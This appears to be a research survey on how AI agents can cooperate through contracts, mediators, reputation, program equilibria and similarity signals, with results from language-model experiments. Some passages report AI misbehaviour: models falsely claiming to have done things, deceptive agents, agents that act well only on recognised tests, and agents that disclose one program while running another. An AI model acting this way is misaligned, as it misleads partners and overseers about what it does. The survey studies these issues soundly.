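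In one experiment, agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned waste from a river. Cleaning earned nothing, so self-interested agents left it to others. A contract let the others pay the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. In another experiment, an ambulance lost 100 points for every step it was delayed, while the cars ahead of it lost only 1. The ambulance could pay those cars to let it through.

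Contracts led to the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma with two, four and eight agents. In the river and traffic games, agents that had first practised under randomly chosen contracts earned more in total than agents trained without contracts, and more than agents that could reward one another but could not commit to doing so in advance. However, the researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

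The proof also shows that the proposer can keep the whole gain for itself by offering terms the others are barely willing to accept. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this unfairness, because it removes the guarantee of the highest total reward.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 3 points by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating on its own. If the partner does not delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting, even if it knows nothing about its partner.

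The players must know the mediator's plan in advance, and the mediator must know who has delegated. The mediator does not have to check whether those players keep their word, because it makes their moves for them. This works only if an agent can really hand over control of its moves.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained a mediator together with the agents it served. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents learned to delegate their decisions to the mediator about 96% of the time. Getting every agent to delegate was harder in larger groups. In a public goods game, each agent could contribute one unit to a pool that grew and was shared equally. Suppose there were three agents, the pool doubled, and the mediator contributed for those who delegated whenever there were at least two. If two agents delegated, the third would gain 4/3 of a unit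 by keeping its own unit and taking a share of the others' pool, compared with 1 by joining.

The solution was for the mediator to contribute only 75% of the time when one agent stayed out, which made staying out worth no more than joining. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator to take such incentives into account. With ten agents, it scored 0.827, where 1 is the best possible result, while a mediator that ignored incentives scored 0.005. In a repeated game with three agents, longer delegations raised the score from 0.478, when agents could withdraw after every step, to 0.986, when each delegation lasted ten steps.

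A mediator that defects to punish agents for not delegating to it also hurts the agents it serves. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduces a mediator that only looks for changes that benefit the delegating agents without making any of them worse off. When it misjudged what the agents wanted, results fell back towards those without a mediator.

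### Deposits and reputation

A contract gives little protection if the party that breaks it cannot or will not pay. A deposit avoids this problem by collecting the money first. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma could hand 2.5 points to a third party, which returns them if the player cooperates and otherwise gives them to the other player. The payoffs are then the same as in the table. The third party has to see what each player did, and both players have to trust it with the money. A player could also gain by falsely accusing its partner. Destroying forfeited deposits would remove this incentive, but the victim of a real defection would then get no compensation.

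Reputation requires no deposit because future partners do the enforcing. Suppose they cooperate with an agent that has a clean record and always defect against one that has ever defected. If the chance of another round is δ, an agent does better by cooperating when

3 / (1 − δ) > 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

The left-hand side is the total from cooperating in every round. The right-hand side is 5 points now and 1 point in each later round. The inequality holds when δ is greater than one half.

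Future partners must be able to see the record, and it must be accurate. It may also need to include the context for each action, because an agent that defected to punish a defector looks like an offender unless the record shows what its partner had done before.

### Which mechanisms language models use well

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these mechanisms except deposits, using five language models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, played both with and without written reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and ran nearly every match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

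For contracts and mediation, each player proposed a contract or a plan for the mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. Each then decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator. For repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. For reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

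The table gives average scores, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common, as might happen if users switched to agents that earned them more. They could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
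| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found the same for eight of nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under all the mechanisms they tested, though in a weaker sense for the simpler version of reputation. Universal defection can be stable too, so the ranking mostly reflects how well the models used each mechanism. Mediation ranked below contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

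Reputation did badly because it still left the models unsure of one another's intentions or strategies. This uncertainty appeared in 58% of the reasoning the researchers examined under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

The average for contracts was high, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers' software enforced every contract perfectly and without charge. Repetition needs no enforcer, so it may be better for agents that expect to meet often and have no court or platform to appeal to.

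### Promises that an agent cannot keep

A contract that ignores motives will penalise an agent that couldn't keep its promise as if it had chosen to break it. In Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, pairs of language-model agents crossed a board of coloured squares. Each move cost a chip of the square's colour, and neither player started with any chips in the other's main colour. A player could promise to pay for one of its partner's later moves. Players broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include both promises that players chose to break and promises they couldn't keep because they had run out of the right chips.

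Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. Another language model turned the terms into code, which transferred the chips automatically. The average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. But a player lost its entire score if it did not have a promised chip when its partner needed it, whether it had planned badly or never meant to hand it over.

Severe penalties can drive away willing partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent sometimes tries to cooperate and fails. It has still made the effort, so it does not get the 2 extra points that a deliberate defector would. If its partner always cooperates, it gets 3 points when it succeeds and 3 − t when it fails. With a failure rate of q, it averages 3 − qt, which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection only if

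q < 2/t

With a penalty of 2.5, the agent gains by signing even if it fails almost 80% of the time. With a penalty of 10, it should refuse if it fails more than 20% of the time. Refusing to sign is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions when the penalty is much larger than deterrence requires.

Some agents do not recognise that they will fail. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI assistants for things such as a reminder the next morning. When the assistants had no tools and no description of their limits, four small open-weight models promised something impossible or falsely said they had done it in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies. Telling the small models that they could act only when the user wrote to them nearly halved their failures.

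These promises were made to users, but the same check could be useful before two agents sign a contract. Whether an agent has the tool or permission it needs depends on how its developer set it up, not on its motives. If the developer will not show the setup to the other side, a third party could inspect it.

A contract could also excuse honest failures, but then someone has to tell them apart from deliberate ones, and an unwilling agent has an incentive to claim that it was unable to comply. It is safer to excuse only failures whose causes leave independent evidence, such as a server log showing that the system denied the agent access to a file.

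### Cases the contract did not foresee

A contract written in code is precise, but it covers only the situations its writers thought of. Wyse and colleagues therefore also tested contracts in ordinary language. A language model reread the whole negotiation at every turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

This flexibility did not help. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few for both players to finish without further trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many of these trades as players with coded contracts. They also cited the contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with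 74% for players with coded contracts. An incomplete agreement can therefore do harm if the agents treat it as complete.

The boards never changed during a game, so the experiment does not show how either kind of contract would handle unexpected changes. Wyse and colleagues expect coded contracts to perform worse in more volatile environments. A contract for such environments could specify who decides when its terms don't cover a situation. Users should make some of these decisions. They had no say when Anthropic's rival coding agents settled their conflict with a contest.

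### Agents that can be copied or replaced

A person who breaks a contract can usually be found later. But Wyse and colleagues point out that AI agents can be started and ended at will, so they may not have the stable reputation that long-term cooperation requires. An agent that will be deleted after its current job has a δ of zero in the reputation inequality. An owner can also replace an agent with a bad record with a new copy that has no record.

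Distrusting all newcomers would protect future partners but also shut out honest agents. A deposit lets a newcomer earn trust without a record, provided that deleting the agent does not release the money. Another solution is to attach the record and the debt to the company or person behind the agent, who will still exist after the agent is deleted. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems that would, among other things, attribute actions to a particular agent, its user or another party.

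An A2A agent's published card names its provider, but this does not show that the provider has agreed to pay for the agent's failures. Tang and colleagues count "A colleague will call you back" as an empty promise when the assistant has no way to pass on the request, because an agent cannot directly commit someone else. Likewise, an agent that signs a contract at its user's expense needs the user's authority, and the other party needs a way to verify that authority.

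An agent's identity also has to distinguish it from other copies of the same model. Two copies may behave alike, so the record of one is some evidence about the other. But they may have different instructions, tools and owners. If a record were attached only to the model, one user's agent would take the blame for what another user told its copy to do.

### Races to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other no good choice but to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it before noticing that the other has, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents that choose purely by expected consequences have a general incentive to commit early, before they know enough to commit wisely.

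He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as an attack, and neither can back down. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which two systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either can see that the other has done so.

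One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters and wait. Kokotajlo replies that each agent still gains by committing a little sooner than the others, even though all would benefit from more time to think. Another objection is that people seldom ruin themselves through rash threats. He replies that a person cannot make a lifelong commitment at will, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its code. He is not certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could avoid it, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

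A waiting period before commitments become binding would give agents time to notice conflicts, though they might then race to exploit the rules for withdrawing. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave them all better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents could keep their demands, without having to agree on what is fair, and agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if bargaining fails.

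However, making conflict less harmful could encourage agents to demand more, and they might disagree about which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) examines when self-interested agents would accept such arrangements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper's results require each agent to verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, which is not possible when the other agent is opaque. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly notes that promises to cooperate only if the other side has made the same promise require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

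## Source code, disclosure and similarity as grounds for trust

An agent that can read its partner's source code may be able to check how the partner will respond before either acts. If the code makes the partner cooperate with any agent that cooperates in return, no court or platform needs to enforce that cooperation, as long as the partner actually runs the code it disclosed.

### Programs that read each other

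In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move, and the players get the payoffs for those two moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests counting a program that never finishes as defecting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one.

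Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. His example for the prisoner's dilemma was a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of CliqueBot get 3 points each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither player gains by switching, even in a single round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program back to work from 1984.

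According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce every set of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to keep its score down. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point.

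CliqueBot is brittle, however. If one developer adds a comment or renames a variable, two programs with the same logic no longer match, and both defect. Agents from different companies would almost never have identical code. A developer could list other acceptable programs, but only ones the developer already knew about.

### Proofs and simulations

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of program texts with a proof about behaviour. The paper's program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

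When two FairBots meet, each one's move depends on a proof about the other's. It may seem that neither can get started and that both will defect. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows otherwise. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem applies to logical systems that include ordinary arithmetic:

if the system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ

Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of φ, each FairBot could use it to prove that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself, making φ true. This follows from the programs' code, so the system proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it also proves φ, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. The argument does not work for mutual defection because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation.

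Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A practical version can only search for proofs up to some maximum length, but it gives the same result if that limit is high enough.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

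Proofs may be impractical when the partner is a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program should run its partner's program instead of reasoning about it. If both programs did only this, they would simulate each other forever, so Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the partner's program and copies its move. When two such programs meet and ε is 0.05, each starts a chain of 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 5 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 points it could get by cooperating.

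| Program | With an exact copy | With the same rule written differently | With a program that always cooperates | With a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Oesterheld's program** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects with probability 1 − ε |

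Simulation is harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and the number of simulations may grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. Programs that share this sequence can reach nearly all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, but simulation without it cannot reach them all.

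### How much an agent needs to see

An agent that has its partner's full source code may still be unable to reach a conclusion about that partner. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) paired two programs that search for proofs up to a fixed length in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. The first defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. They prove that neither program finds such a proof, whatever the length limit, so the first always defects and the second always cooperates.

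The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so they must make opposite moves. Since the first never cooperates with a defector, it must defect. The second cooperates by default and gets no points, even though it could read all of its partner's code.

Real agents will often have only partial information, such as which company built the partner. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its partner submitted. They define transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's program that the partial information removes, and caution as the minimum probability required that the partner is one the program would cooperate with.

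The tests covered eight simple programs at many levels of transparency and caution. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Raising transparency to 0.48 produced a fully cooperative equilibrium, and in simulations where higher-scoring programs became more common, every population reached it. With caution at 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough when the information was about the programs' behaviour, and 0.07 was enough when it was about the text of their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

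These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about the length of certain proofs, which is an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some forms of disclosure make no difference. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its partner. If each player submits a single program, the equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. An agent can make this kind of replacement if it publishes one program and secretly runs another. Publishing code therefore helps only if the partner can verify which program is running.

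### Language models that write readable programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behaviour from its code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. It must therefore have followed the logic of the code to a large extent, instead of recognising famous strategies by name. Models had more difficulty with strategies that made random choices.

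Even 88% accuracy means about one mistake in eight. The test also covered only how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, which is easier to predict than how it treats a program that reads its code.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play for them. Each program could read the other's code during play. After each game of ten rounds, the agents saw the result and their partner's program, then wrote new programs for the next game. They did this ten times. The researchers gave the agents one of three goals:

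- Payoff-maximising agents tried only to score as highly as possible.
- Cooperative agents also tried to score highly, but without deceiving or exploiting their partner.
- Deceptive agents could mislead their partner, including through the way they presented their code.

All three kinds of agent generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and deceptive agents did not score much higher than their partners despite their instructions. Cooperative agents often protected themselves by writing programs that countered their partner's previous program.

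The programs used the other side's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents switched from complicated code-reading programs to simple ones similar to tit-for-tat, which respond to what the partner does. In the Coin Game, where players collect coloured coins on a grid, the agents' programs became more complex.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if higher-scoring kinds of agents became more common. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code therefore did not reliably favour cooperative agents in these two games with this one model.

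### Disclosing information on conditions

An agent may want to reveal facts that help its partner cooperate but worry that the partner will use them against it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries disputing territory. Country A proposes how to divide it, and country B either accepts or goes to war. Only B knows whether its army is strong.

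Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. B would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. A strong B will therefore accept no less than 0.6, and a weak B no less than 0.2. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, A does best by offering 0.2. If B is in fact strong, it refuses and they fight, which leaves A with 0.2 and B with 0.6 on average. Both would have preferred a settlement that gave A 0.3 and B 0.7.

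B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in B's defences, which A could then attack. If B would lose more from this attack than it would gain from the settlement, it will keep the inspectors out, and the war will happen even though B could have proved its strength.

Conditional disclosure removes this risk by having B let the inspectors in only if A has bound itself to offer the agreed division and not to attack the weak point. If both sides have secrets, each reveals its own only to a partner that has made a matching commitment. A player that submits a different commitment learns nothing, and the others choose actions that keep its payoff low.

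DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get under this punishment. That includes every outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Their first version, like CliqueBot, recognises only specific commitments. They also describe programs that use Oesterheld's simulation method, so they can cooperate with differently written partners, though a player might still gain a tiny amount by switching programs.

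The proof assumes that a player can withhold information but cannot fake it, that commitments are binding, and that each side can inspect the other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities and present the result as an upper limit on what more transparent agents could achieve. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* raises the practical concern that developers may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

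### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

CliqueBot cooperates because its partner is identical. Two agents that are only similar might also have a reason to cooperate. They could receive a similarity signal, which is information about how similar their decisions are, without showing each other any code.

Whether such a signal should matter is controversial. Suppose an agent knows that its partner nearly always makes the same choice as it does. According to evidential decision theory, the agent should cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that its partner will cooperate. According to causal decision theory, it should defect, because its choice does not cause the partner's, and defecting gives it a better outcome whatever the partner does.

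Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium that covers both views. Let s be the strategy that both players follow, s′ any alternative, and b their similarity, from 0 to 1. Write u(x, y) for a player's expected score when it plays x and its partner plays y. Then s is a similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s)

On the right-hand side, if one player switches to s′, its partner makes the same switch with probability b. With b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. With b = 1, the players are effectively copies and must choose the shared strategy that gives them the highest score.

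With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that switches from cooperating to always defecting expects 5(1 − b) + b, or 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 points from mutual cooperation once b reaches 1/2. But a player could also defect only some of the time. If it defects with probability d, its partner defects with probability bd, and the player's expected score is

3 + (2 − 3b)d − bd²

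When d is small, the last term hardly matters, so the player gains by defecting occasionally if b is less than 2/3. Occasional defections are harder to deter because the two players seldom defect at the same time. Full cooperation is therefore a similarity equilibrium only when b is at least 2/3. Just below that point, the gain from defecting is small. At b = 0.6, a player does best by defecting one time in six, which gains it less than 0.02 points.

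### How nine models responded to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which both thresholds are 1/2. They told nine language models that another agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, that the other agent had the same information, and that each agent was trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten decisions from each model at each similarity level from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10.

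Six models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. The oldest model, GPT-4o, chose fairly randomly throughout.

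Similarity alone does not make a partner cooperative. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini, for example, both defect. In one explanation at 100% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that an identical reasoner would also see that defection always yields more, so both would defect.

The models that cooperated were mostly trying to raise their own scores. Another model analysed their written reasoning and found self-interest throughout, but rarely any concern for the players' combined score. Their behaviour also responded to the payoffs roughly as the theory predicts. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation enough to lower the threshold to 20% or 10%, the Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma models almost always cooperated once similarity scores reached 10 to 30%.

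Other changes affected the models' choices even though they should not have. When the instructions said how "different" the agents were instead of how "similar", Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but did not reveal it.

Similarity is less useful in larger groups. If an agent is 50% similar to each of two partners, there is only a 25% chance that both will follow its decision to cooperate. In a three-player game where each could contribute to a shared pool, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, and Claude never did, but Gemini contributed at high rates when the similarity score was 60% or more.

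### Scores that measure the wrong thing

A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it reflects how the partner will act. Kundu and colleagues tested whether five of the models accounted for this by telling them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, questions about decision theory and difficult academic questions. In two cases, an outside process had assigned each agent a random series of coin tosses or die rolls, and the score measured only how often the two series matched.

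The source of the score made little difference to the models' decisions. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised these scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. An agent that wants to exploit such models could show them a high score from an irrelevant test.

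The models also tended to overrate their similarity to others. The researchers compared the models' answers on several tests, then asked each model to rate its similarity to another after reading that model's answers and reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the models' answers agreed so rarely that similarity scores based on agreement led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02 points. Mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2. When the models judged similarity themselves, they gave higher scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

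Agreement on academic questions may be a poor measure of how two agents will treat each other, so the lower score was not necessarily right. But the models' higher ratings do not show that they had found a better measure. The extra cooperation raised the average payoff in this group, but GPT-5.4 mini could exploit any model that trusted its own rating, taking 3 points and leaving that model with none.

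Scores based on answers to the personality and moral questions led to higher average payoffs, 1.71 and 1.73. This is about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation achieved in CoopEval, although the two studies used different models. These scores also seemed more relevant to the decision, but nobody had shown that agents with similar answers would make similar choices in the game.

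### When openness hurts

An agent that always cooperates gives its partner a reason to defect if the partner can read its code. PrudentBot, for example, defects against such an agent because it cannot prove that the agent would defect against a program that always defects. A partner that could not read the code would have to consider that the agent's cooperation might be conditional. Disclosing code is safer for an agent whose cooperation depends on its partner's.

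Some information is also dangerous to reveal, whatever the agent's policy is. Suppose a shopping agent's code shows that its user will pay up to $100. A seller that reads the code can ask for exactly $100, even if it would have accepted $60. The shopping agent needs a way to prove that it will honour a deal without revealing the user's limit, just as country B needs a way to prove its strength without exposing its weak point.

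Learning what kind of partner one has can also reduce cooperation. The learning agents trained by Weis and colleagues stopped cooperating when they were told this from the start. People can react similarly. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a computer program, and sometimes misled them about which it was. The programs were better than people at encouraging cooperation when players thought the programs were human, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with a program. Hiding a program's identity would have produced more cooperation, but it would have required deceiving the players.

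### What code leaves unknown about a neural network

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, and their behaviour follows directly from their text. The code that runs a language model is of very little use for predicting what the model will do, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Duclaux and colleagues also acknowledge the gap between their small programs and such networks, but they expect methods for interpreting a network's internal activity to help agents predict one another.

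With access to the weights, an agent could simulate its partner instead. It would also need the partner's instructions, tools and current information, some of which may be confidential. Two agents with the same weights can behave differently if their users give them different instructions. The simulated partner must also be unable to tell the simulation from the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent that can recognize tests can behave well on them and differently on everything else.

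Even a perfect simulation shows only what the partner would do. That is enough for FairBot in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because its choice depends on its partner's move and not on the reason for it. But the simulation alone cannot identify the partner's aim, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that opposite aims can fit the same complete policy. An agent that expects to meet situations it has not simulated would still have to make assumptions about what its partner wants and how competently the partner pursues it.

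Developers can avoid part of this problem by having the network write a short program that acts for it, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did. The partner can then check the program without understanding the network. But a cooperative agent and a deceptive one waiting for a better opportunity might both submit tit-for-tat, and either could submit a different program in the next game.
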